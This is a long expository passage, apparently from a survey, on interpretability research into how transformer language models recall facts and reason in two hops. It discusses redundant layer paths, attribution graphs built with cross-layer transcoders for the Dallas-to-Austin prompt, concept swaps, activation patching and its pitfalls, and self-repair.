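In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues found both components that move information and components that compute the answer in the same model. For "The official language of France is", they identified attention heads that attend to "France" and transfer information from it, and the answer "French" emerged after the MLP in layer 17. Across several kinds of fact, they deleted more than 90 percent of the connections between components and kept over 70 percent of the model's performance. Keeping a random set of connections of the same size preserved none of it.

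Merullo and colleagues also compared recalled answers with answers that appear in the prompt. Removing a set of middle and late MLP layers seriously hurt performance when the model had to recall the answer from its weights, but did comparatively little harm when the prompt contained the answer. They concluded that MLPs support recall and that attention copies from the context. This comparison doesn't show whether attention also moves recalled facts between tokens, as it seemed to in about two thirds of Geva and colleagues' prompts.

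A model may use both movement and computation to recall a single fact. One attention head may move the answer to the last token while another moves the entity there, and an MLP at that token may then process both. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 paper by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, similarly describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct attribute.

### Redundant paths in newer models

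The experiments so far used models from 2023 or earlier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, to find out which layers must process an entity's vector before the model can recall a given fact. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

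The correct answer to the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" is "German". The method first finds the lowest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To test a layer, it copies that layer's vectors for "Angela Merkel" into every layer above, so that those layers can't develop them further, and checks whether the model still answers "German".

The second step identifies which layers below that point the model can skip. It uses a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English". For example, to test whether Merkel's vectors can skip layers 0 to 3, the method feeds the input vectors for her name into layer 4 and fills the skipped layers with vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still outputs "German", those layers weren't necessary. From layer 4, the method again makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, perhaps to layer 8, and continues until the vectors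 need no further processing. The layers where it lands form a path.

Hochman and colleagues ran the search twice. The first search, for the primary path, had to finish by the layer found in the first step. The second, for an alternative path, could finish at any depth.

| | Llama primary | Llama alternative | Qwen primary | Qwen alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length (input vector included) | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
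| Average final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average number of layers skipped at a time | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Primary paths end early and usually need several layers, so no single layer retrieves the fact. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of them are non-contiguous, meaning they skip at least one layer, compared with only 33.1 percent in Llama. An alternative path existed for 82.7 percent of the facts in Qwen and 80.1 percent in Llama. Joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer for about a third of the prompts.

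This redundancy may explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes some necessary stage of the process, even if the fact isn't stored there. Whether the models normally use the alternative paths is unclear, because the search forces them to. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors, the paths ended three or four layers later, but their length hardly changed.

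The early end of the primary paths is consistent with a carried answer but doesn't establish one. By layer 5 in Llama, on average, the entity's vectors need no more processing. Later layers still use them, since replacing them from that point on with another entity's vectors destroyed the answer more than 99 percent of the time in both models. But the vectors might hold only enough information to identify Merkel, with a later component supplying "German".

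Hochman and colleagues found some evidence against that reading. They inserted vectors from the paths into a prompt that leads the model to name and describe the entity a vector represents. Llama produced the full name for only 12.9 percent of the primary paths, and Qwen for 9.1 percent. So the vectors don't seem to hold a name for later layers to look up, although a model may be able to identify an entity without being able to write out its name.

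The entity's final vector also doesn't always contain all the information the model needs to answer. When Hochman and colleagues kept this vector in the upper layers but put the other entity's vectors in all the lower ones, the answer was wrong in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen. In about half of the primary paths in Llama, and nearly two thirds in Qwen, at least one layer along the path had to send information to later tokens before the path was complete. So a model can start moving information about an entity while it is still computing the entity's vector.

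### Differences between model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts for each. Causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B again pointed to early MLP layers at the entity's last token. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had a notably large effect at the same token.

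A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the entity's vector but kept the output of one layer, the one where the effect was most concentrated, at its noisy value. In Qwen, this removed 8 percent of the benefit when the layer was attention and 84 percent when it was an MLP. The figures for Llama were 11 and 89 percent, so the two families looked alike by this measure. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a single blocked attention layer. They put more trust in a third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In that test, early attention in Qwen mattered again.

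That still doesn't show that Qwen stores facts in its attention layers. In the athlete study, removing attention from either of the first two layers of Pythia was catastrophic, even though the MLPs did the lookup, because attention had to assemble the name first. But when Choe and colleagues repeated the causal tracing with single-token names, which need no assembling, early attention still stood out in Qwen. Early attention isn't important only in Qwen, since blocking it also caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B. For deciding whether the answer is computed or moved, the component involved matters less than where the recall happens, and in all of these families the early layers at the entity's token are important.

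### Why the stage matters

Recalling a single fact can involve computing it at the entity's token and then moving it to the last token. In Pythia, an experiment on layers 2 to 6 shows the model turning a name into a sport, and an experiment on layer 16 shows a head moving a sport that is already there. Both results are correct for the layers tested. For other facts, some of the retrieval may happen during or after this move, in heads that link names to attributes or in MLPs at the last token. Swapping one country for another in a one-fact prompt can't show which of these happens if the directions are contaminated.

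When a prompt contains the word "Texas", the first few layers can add Austin to its vector. But in the Dallas prompt, the model has to derive Texas first, and by then the layers that normally enrich "Texas" may already have run. The model might then rely on a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, or later layers might also be able to look up the capital of Texas.

The alternative paths partly support this second possibility, because they show that later layers can often develop an entity's vector when the early ones are bypassed. But in those experiments the later layers received the input vectors of a written name. A representation of Texas that the model derives inside the "Dallas" vector may be encoded differently, and the same layers might not be able to use it.

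## What do attribution graphs show about the intermediate concept?

To learn whether later layers use a representation of Texas that the model derived itself, researchers have to find that representation and trace its effects on the answer. They try to do both for a single prompt with an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges represent the influence of one feature on another or on the output. The best-known example is Lindsey and colleagues' graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the Dallas prompt. It shows one path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a second that bypasses Texas.

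### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build attribution graphs. The main obstacle is the MLP layers, which are non-linear and have neurons that are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the MLPs' outputs from the same inputs, using only a small number of active features.

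They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x(k) for the residual stream at layer k,

a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) · x(k))

ŷ(m) = Σ_{k ≤ m} W_dec(k→m) · a(k)

The first equation gives the activations of the features at layer k. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second equation predicts the MLP output at layer m by summing the contributions from features at that layer and all lower layers. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the real output, with a penalty for active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent.

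Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for tracing an answer, so the researchers build a corrected copy for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each token and layer, as constants called error nodes. These constants guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

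With these parts frozen, one feature can affect the input of another only through multiplication and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source. The virtual weight w(s→t) sums every linear path from the source's output to the target's input, whether through the residual stream or attention heads. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.2 to a later feature, it adds 0.8 to that feature's input. The target fires if the sum of its incoming edges passes its threshold, which is the only non-linear step left in the graph.

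The attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature and the words it promotes, and groups features with the same role into a supernode.

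### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues found several features that respond to different contexts involving Texas, none specific to Dallas or Austin, and grouped them as "Texas". A "say a capital" group promotes the names of capitals in general. One of its features favours U.S. state capitals, and another often fires just before a country's capital, such as Paris or Canberra. The features in the "say Austin" group all promote the word "Austin" in this prompt, even if they respond to something broader in other contexts. One of them fires on landmarks in central Texas.

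In the graph, the features for "Dallas" activate the "Texas" group, with some contribution from the features for "state". In parallel, the features for "capital" activate the "say a capital" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then raise the score of Austin, partly through the "say Austin" group and partly through direct edges to the output. Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut. They conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and shortcut reasoning to produce this answer.

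These findings describe the corrected copy of the model. To test them on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to minus two times its normal activation.

| Suppressed group | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Texas | No word above 11%; Austin at 6% |
| capital | Texas (66%) |
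| say a capital | Texas (76%) |
| state | Austin (91%) |

Suppressing "Dallas" also turned off the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly active, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing either of the two groups of capital features made it answer "Texas", the same mistake Gemma makes when it answers "Florida" for Tampa. The request for a capital and the identity of the state therefore seem separate enough to remove one and keep the other.

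The result for the "Texas" group counts against a pure shortcut, since Austin fell to 6 percent even though the direct edge from "Dallas" was still there. But it reveals little about the shortcut's usual contribution, because setting a feature to minus two times its activation makes it work against whatever it used to support. Suppose the route through Texas adds 2 to Austin's score and the direct route adds 3. Suppression turns the 2 into −4, so the total drops from 5 to −1, although the shortcut had supplied most of the original score. The table may show this effect. The model still named a capital when the "Texas" features merely became inactive because "Dallas" was suppressed, but "located" and "not" were among the most likely words when the researchers drove those features below zero.

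Lindsey and colleagues also measured how suppressing each group changed the others, and most changes matched the graph. Some of this agreement is automatic because their procedure, constrained patching, holds the model's MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, apart from the edit itself. Within that range, the edit's direct effects must match the graph. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

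### Swapping in other places

Lindsey and colleagues also built a graph for a prompt about the state containing Oakland, and found a "California" group of features where the first graph had a "Texas" group. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. They repeated the swap with features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki.

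| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

In every case, the "Texas" features were set to minus two times their normal activation. Features for places that are not U.S. states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanisms at work in this prompt.

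A stored link from Dallas can't easily explain these answers. No training data pairs Dallas with Constantinople as the capital of its state, so the answer must come from the injected features or from how later components process them. The swap can't be used to distinguish these two sources if the "Byzantine Empire" features already add part of the representation of Constantinople to the vector.

The strengths make this worry more serious, because a stronger swap needs less contamination to bring in a new answer. Take the toy carried-answer vector T + 0.6A, and suppose that each state's feature, at its normal activation, also writes an amount e of that state's capital. Moving the "Texas" feature from 1 to −2 times its normal activation and adding the "California" feature at strength 2 leaves

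Austin: 0.6 − 3e

Sacramento: 2e

The toy model outputs Sacramento once e is above 0.12, and at strength 8 an e of about 0.055 is enough. The toy model doesn't show how pure the real features are, and the researchers picked "Texas" features that did not look specific to Austin. But they judged this mainly from the contexts in which the features fire, and a feature that fires on Texas in general may still write "Austin" among other things.

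### The same graph in an open model

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can repeat the experiment on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released software for this and tried it on the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. The graph again had a "Texas" group, made up of six features at the "Dallas" token between layers 4 and 20. The layer-20 feature also fires at "is", and this second firing could be a copied intermediate.

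For the swap, Hanna and colleagues set the "Texas" features to minus four times their activation and the "California" features to ten times theirs, in layers 16 to 21. They chose these layers because all the edited features can have an effect by then. After the swap, Sacramento replaced Austin as the top answer, with 30 percent, and Austin fell from 44 percent to 9 percent.

The second most likely word after the swap, at 11 percent, was "San", which begins San Francisco and San Diego but not Sacramento, the capital. The injected features may therefore promote Californian cities generally, with the question favouring the capital among them. This would happen if the features were a bundle of facts about California, or if the model represented California properly but was unsure what the question asked for. The swap was also much less decisive than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though it was stronger,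 so the two models may not rely on the route through Texas and on other routes in the same proportions.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, compared the features in the Dallas and Oakland graphs for Gemma-2-2B. He recorded where each feature fired on a set of related prompts, then used fixed rules to sort the features into groups. Of 39 features in the Dallas graph, 25 behaved the same way for Oakland. These came from layer 6 on average and included those for "capital" and "containing". The other 14 came from layer 16 on average and included those that promote "Austin".

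We would expect this if the early layers process the question and the later ones produce the answer. But it doesn't favour one account over another, because changing Dallas to Oakland changes both the state and the capital. Birardi describes his validation as correlational and leaves interventions for future work. He also found almost no correlation (r = 0.02) between how strongly a feature fires and how much it influences the output in the graph, so a Texas feature that fires strongly may contribute little to the answer.

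### One hundred capitals

A few graphs can't show how common an intermediate concept is, and annotating even one by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) therefore used another language model, GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini described each feature based on five example texts and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then sorted the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merged or dropped groups that seemed redundant or irrelevant.

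They applied this to Gemma-2-2B on 100 two-hop questions about capitals, one for each of the 50 U.S. states and 50 for countries. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate concept in 97 of the graphs. The researchers examined the other three themselves and found that two had features for the right state or country that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and the third had no such features left after pruning.

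To test whether these groups affect the answer, Patel and colleagues set them to zero or doubled them. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, both on questions Gemma had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. Setting a group to zero is a cleaner test than multiplying it by a negative number, because it removes the group's contribution without pushing in the opposite direction.

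A graph can contain the correct state even when the model fails to name the capital, so finding the state doesn't show that the second hop succeeded. But doubling the state features also helped on questions the model got wrong, so some failures may come from a representation of the state that is too weak, or from other influences that outweigh it.

The figure of 97 could be somewhat too high. GPT-5 mini saw the question and Gemma's top three predictions along with the feature descriptions, so it could work out which state to look for. A stricter test would have it identify the groups from the descriptions alone. But the interventions would probably not work so consistently if the groups were mostly invented.

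Patel and colleagues also compared automatic groups with human ones on 15 other graphs. They gave a language model a description of a group and asked it which one of ten features belonged to that group. The model was right 67 percent of the time for human groups and 81 percent for automatic groups of similar size. This shows that the automatic groups are easy to describe, but not that the features in a group do the same thing inside Gemma. The method also ignores each feature's position and the edges between features.

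### Three ways to get the same edge

None of these graphs establishes whether Austin is computed from Texas, even if we accept every node and label. The size of an edge from a "Texas" feature to a "say Austin" feature depends on what the first feature writes, what any attention heads between them do to it, and what the second feature detects. The association between Texas and Austin could be in any of the three.

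Let T and A again be perpendicular unit vectors for Texas and Austin, and let the "Texas" feature have an activation of 1.

| Location of the association | "Texas" feature writes | Route passes on | "Say Austin" feature detects | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | T + 0.6A | T + 0.6A | A | 0.6 |
| Attention head | T | 0.6A | A | 0.6 |
| "Say Austin" feature | T | T | 0.6T | 0.6 |

The first row is a carried answer because the "Texas" feature writes both Texas and Austin into the vector, and the "say Austin" feature only reads Austin from it. The other two rows are transformations because the component that produces Austin takes Texas as its input. The graph shows all three as an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" with a weight of 0.6.

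A feature that fires for the first time may therefore represent existing information in a new direction rather than a computed answer. The "say Austin" feature also needs input from "say a capital", but this doesn't show whether the model computes the capital or selects a stored one, because both depend on the question.

The same doubt applies to the direct edges to the output. These edges connect "Texas" to the word "Austin" with no other feature in between, so the influence runs only through attention heads and the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues found similar edges for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model, where the features for Michael Jordan directly raise the score of "basketball". For Texas, an attention head might move a stored "Austin", as in the athlete study, or it might turn the state into the capital itself, as the country-to-capital heads in Pythia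 12B seem to do.

The weights contain more information than the graph. A researcher could measure how much of the vector that a "Texas" feature writes lies along an independently estimated direction for Austin, then check what the "say Austin" feature detects. If the overlap were near zero and the "say Austin" feature responded strongly to Texas, the third row would be the likely explanation. This test is harder in a real model than with the toy directions, because a real feature writes to many layers and the encoding of Austin may change between them.

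### How a transcoder can shorten the chain

A cross-layer transcoder can merge several steps of the original model into a single feature, because one feature can write different vectors to different layers. For example, if an MLP in layer 8 writes Texas and an MLP in layer 12 reads Texas and writes Austin, the transcoder could imitate both with one feature that reads at layer 8, writes Texas there and writes Austin at layer 12. Training favours this because it penalises two active features more than one. The graph would then show a single feature labelled "Texas" and omit the step from Texas to Austin, so a real transformation would look like a carried answer.

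Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" to compare a cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer, whose features can write only to the layer they read from. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced them all. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

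This mostly just removes repetition. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced one another through later layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this. If Texas and Austin reinforce each other in the same way, a single arrow from one to the other omits the influence in the opposite direction, and it may make little sense to ask which was computed from which.

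The shortcut edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be an artifact of how the graph is built. A "Dallas" feature that fires in an early layer can write directly to the layers where the model would otherwise use Texas. The graph would then have this edge even if the original model had gone through Texas. Other experiments provide good evidence that models use real shortcuts, but this edge alone can't establish one.

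A transcoder feature has one activation for everything it writes, which limits the steps it can absorb. It can absorb steps that the model takes every time it represents Texas, such as adding a standard set of facts about the state, but it can't so easily absorb a step that happens only when the question asks for a capital. Per-layer transcoders, like those that Patel and colleagues used, avoid this problem but produce longer and less complete graphs.

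### Errors, attention and labels

Error nodes, which represent activity that the features fail to capture, have no incoming edges. If part of the step from Texas to Austin takes place in that activity, the graph shows an unexplained contribution to Austin with no link back to Texas. According to Birardi's figures for the Dallas graph, features alone account for 72 percent of the influence from the input words to the answer when all features are included. This falls to 57 percent in his simplified version, which treats omitted features as errors. The remainder could include either a second route through Texas or a shortcut that bypasses it.

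Because attention is frozen, a graph also traces what a head carries from "Dallas" to "is" but doesn't show why the head attends to "Dallas". Under the bundle version of the carried-answer account, the word "capital" might act by making a head that reads out capitals attend to the city. The graph would then include the capital that arrives, but not the role of the word "capital" in selecting it. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed during their interventions, so these can't reveal an influence of Texas on where the model attends. Hanna and colleagues mention newer work that tries to include attention in the graphs.

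Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. They switched off one feature at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its influence on another feature in the graph and the actual effect. One layer after an edit, the overall patterns of change in the corrected copy and the original were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they differed more with each later layer. A single edge is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain, which matters for the Dallas argument because it depends on a chain.

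The published examples are also the ones that worked, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. To avoid fitting the groups of features to the results, they fixed the group labels before running the interventions, but the boundaries between groups are still a matter of judgement. For example, they put a feature that fires on landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group because it promotes the word "Austin". Someone who looked only at the landmarks might have put it in the "Texas" group, and swapping that group would then, by definition, have removed part of the answer.

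In Birardi's example from Gemma, an automatic labeller had called one early feature "AssemblyCulture", while his method named it "(texas) related". He checked the new name against the text on which the feature fires most strongly, a Texas government document that contains both "Texas" and "Austin".

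## What can changing an internal state prove?

An attribution graph suggests that the model's representation of Texas contributes to its answer, "Austin". Researchers test this by editing the model's internal vectors and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the edited vectors can affect the answer. Whether the experiment supports a stronger conclusion depends on which run the researchers edit, what the edit leaves unchanged, and how they measure the change.

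### Restoring and corrupting

Activation patching can go in two directions. Here the clean run uses the Dallas prompt, and the corrupted run replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland". Pasting a vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer "Austin". The reverse, which they call noising, tests whether the clean vector was necessary to keep that answer. They stress that neither result implies the other.

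Suppose a component writes Austin only if it receives both Texas and the request for a capital. This is an AND circuit. In an OR circuit, either of two inputs is enough, such as a route through Texas or a direct route from Dallas. If the corrupted run lacks both inputs, the two tests give opposite results.

| Circuit | Restore one input in the corrupted run | Corrupt one input in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
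| AND | Austin doesn't return | Austin disappears |
| OR | Austin returns | Austin stays |

Only corrupting inputs, one at a time, would make both routes in an OR circuit look unimportant, because the other route still produces the output. An AND circuit needs both inputs, so only restoring them one at a time would miss both.

The choice of prompts determines which inputs the corrupted run lacks. The Dallas and Oakland prompts both ask for a capital, so restoring Texas alone could bring back the answer Austin. If the corrupted prompt asked for the largest city in the state containing Oakland, restoring Texas should produce Houston instead. A successful patch therefore shows only that the restored representation is sufficient in the context that receives it. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, makes the same qualification.

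Sufficiency is also easy to show for late vectors. The top vector at "is" has already received everything the model will use, so restoring it always brings back Austin, regardless of where the model computed that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking that a proposed circuit is complete by corrupting everything outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and testing whether the behaviour persists.

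### What each edit holds fixed

Let h be the vector at "Dallas" and h′ the vector at "Oakland" after the same layer, and let d be a unit vector.

| Edit | New vector | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector patch | h′ | The vectors of all other tokens at that layer |
| One-direction patch | h + (h′·d − h·d)d | Those vectors, and everything in h perpendicular to d |
| Concept swap | h with Texas removed and California added | Those vectors, and everything in h perpendicular to both directions |
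| Ablation of a direction | h − (h·d)d | Those vectors, and everything in h perpendicular to d |
| Path patch | Any of the above, but for one later component only | The input that every other component gets from h |

Patching the whole vector at "Dallas" changes all the information at that token, but not what attention has already moved to other tokens. If information about Texas reached "is" in an earlier layer, it stays there. A concept swap is narrower, provided that the directions being swapped don't also contain part of the answer.

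Ablation removes part of a model's internal state without replacing it. It can show that the answer "Austin" depends on the Texas direction, but it gives researchers no specific new answer to expect, so a real dependence is hard to distinguish from general damage to the model. Setting activations to zero is also arbitrary, and some researchers substitute an average value. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer values from another prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal states.

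Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, the representation of Texas raises Austin's score only through a later MLP. In the second, it raises the score directly, and the MLP also takes it as input and amplifies the effect. Changing the representation only along its direct path to the output changes Austin's score in the second arrangement but not in the first.

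The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the causal tracing of GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared the random noise used by Meng and colleagues with swapping in another real name, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. They don't dismiss the earlier results, and in some arithmetic tasks the real replacements gave the sharper peak.

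They also found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. With noise and windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The peak is evidence about the whole window, since the layer at its centre may have little effect alone.

### How to measure the change

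Suppose Austin and Sacramento are the only possible answers, and a patch lowers Austin's logit by 3 relative to Sacramento's. The table shows how this patch affects a model that starts out confident and one that doesn't.

| Metric | Austin starts 6 ahead | Austin starts 2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Austin, unchanged | Changes to Sacramento |
| Probability of Austin | 99.8% → 95.3% | 88.1% → 26.9% |
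| Change in log-probability of Austin | −0.05 | −1.19 |
| Change in logit difference | −3 | −3 |

The patch looks minor in one model and decisive in the other by every metric except the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add their contributions to the residual stream and those contributions translate almost linearly into logits. The changes in probability don't show which model depends more on its representation of Texas, because Claude 3.5 Haiku gave Austin a much higher probability than Gemma-2-2B did before Texas was swapped for California.

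The choice of metric can change where factual recall seems to happen. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the total effect at the last token of the entity's name was 4.33 times the effect at the name's middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise instead of real replacements, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the smaller effect when measured by logit difference.

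Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", although two of its attention heads make that answer less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 3 percent, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Measuring probability missed one of the two heads, while measuring logit difference detected both.

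Log-probability barely rises once the right answer is already the model's top guess. It also can't distinguish a component that promotes Austin from one that promotes all capitals. Subtracting Sacramento's logit from Austin's cancels out such a general effect. But Sacramento starts far ahead in the Oakland run, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers Sacramento's logit and seems to favour Austin. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

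### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

A one-direction patch can produce exactly the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

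Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4/√2 along this direction. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is what we would expect if this direction carried the input, but the third number is still 1. The disconnected number determined the size of the edit, and the edit changed the output through the dormant number.

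This can happen in an MLP layer because many directions in its neuron activations don't affect its output. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, but each layer writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to control the model's representation of where the repeated name (John) first appeared. Patching it cut the right name's logit lead by 46.7 percent on average. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the cut was only 13.5 percent, and patching all the MLP's neurons at once increased the lead by 8 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream after the same layer cut the lead by 140.7 percent, which reversed it, and the cut was still 127.5 percent after a similar removal.

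Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing activations along a single direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but not when the direction's disconnected part was removed. They suggest that this is why some methods can edit a fact in layers that don't store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) follows the real signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. They consider overlap with disconnected directions an ordinary feature of a network's geometry.

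The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remainder. After removal, the real direction and the misleading one both point along (0, 2, 1). If each is rescaled to length one, both patches give 5. Without rescaling, they give 1.8 and 2.6. Either way, this test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, so resolving the dispute depends on the experiments with GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues object that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a null result. A fall in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent would be enough to halve the logit lead. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a consistent shift of this size from one of them matters even if it rarely changes the answer. For the Eiffel Tower experiment, Wu and colleagues point out that each direction came from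 a single pair of facts, so training it to produce Rome shows little except that the model can output Rome.

The two sides give compatible practical advice. Wu and colleagues recommend training directions on many examples and testing them on others. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because every update to a token must pass through it. Concept swaps at "Dallas" usually patch the residual stream, but a swap at eight times normal strength might still activate components that would otherwise stay inactive.

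### Repair after damage

According to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output means that the relevant information was somewhere else. This doesn't follow, because later layers can compensate for what an edit removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a component x that passes on an input u, and a later component f that can respond to both:

y = x + f(x, u)

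In self-repair, f is zero when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. If u is 3, x supplies the whole output of 3 in a normal run. Setting x to zero makes f supply the 3 instead, so the output doesn't change. In what the paper calls erasure, f is always −x, so the output is zero whatever the value of x. Ablating x has no effect on the output in either case, even though x supplied all of it in the first.

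GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this on the John and Mary task. When researchers ablate a head that copies the right name to the output, backup heads start copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent compensation from work on the Hydra effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 3 to Austin's score would seem to add only 0.9. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, found that models of various families and sizes repair themselves when single attention heads are ablated, but the repair is imperfect and noisy.

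If the model still answers Austin after we ablate its representation of Texas, it may still have used Texas in the normal run, with a backup mechanism becoming active only after the ablation. Freezing the later components at their normal values prevents this repair and shows a head's direct contribution. But it also stops them from turning Texas into Austin, so it can't measure the full effect of the intermediate concept. Replacing Texas with California may cause less repair than deleting it, since the later layers still receive a plausible state, but this isn't guaranteed.

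### Testing for a "state" variable

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The prediction comes from an algorithm that the model might be following, in this case

s = state(city)

answer = capital(s)

Suppose V, some part of the model's vector at "Dallas", is claimed to play the role of s. The experimenter takes the value of s from a source prompt about Oakland and puts it into the algorithm's run on Dallas, which gives capital(California) = Sacramento. The experimenter then replaces V in the model's run on Dallas with its value from the Oakland run and checks whether the model also answers Sacramento. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these trials in which the model and the algorithm agree, measured over many pairs of prompts.

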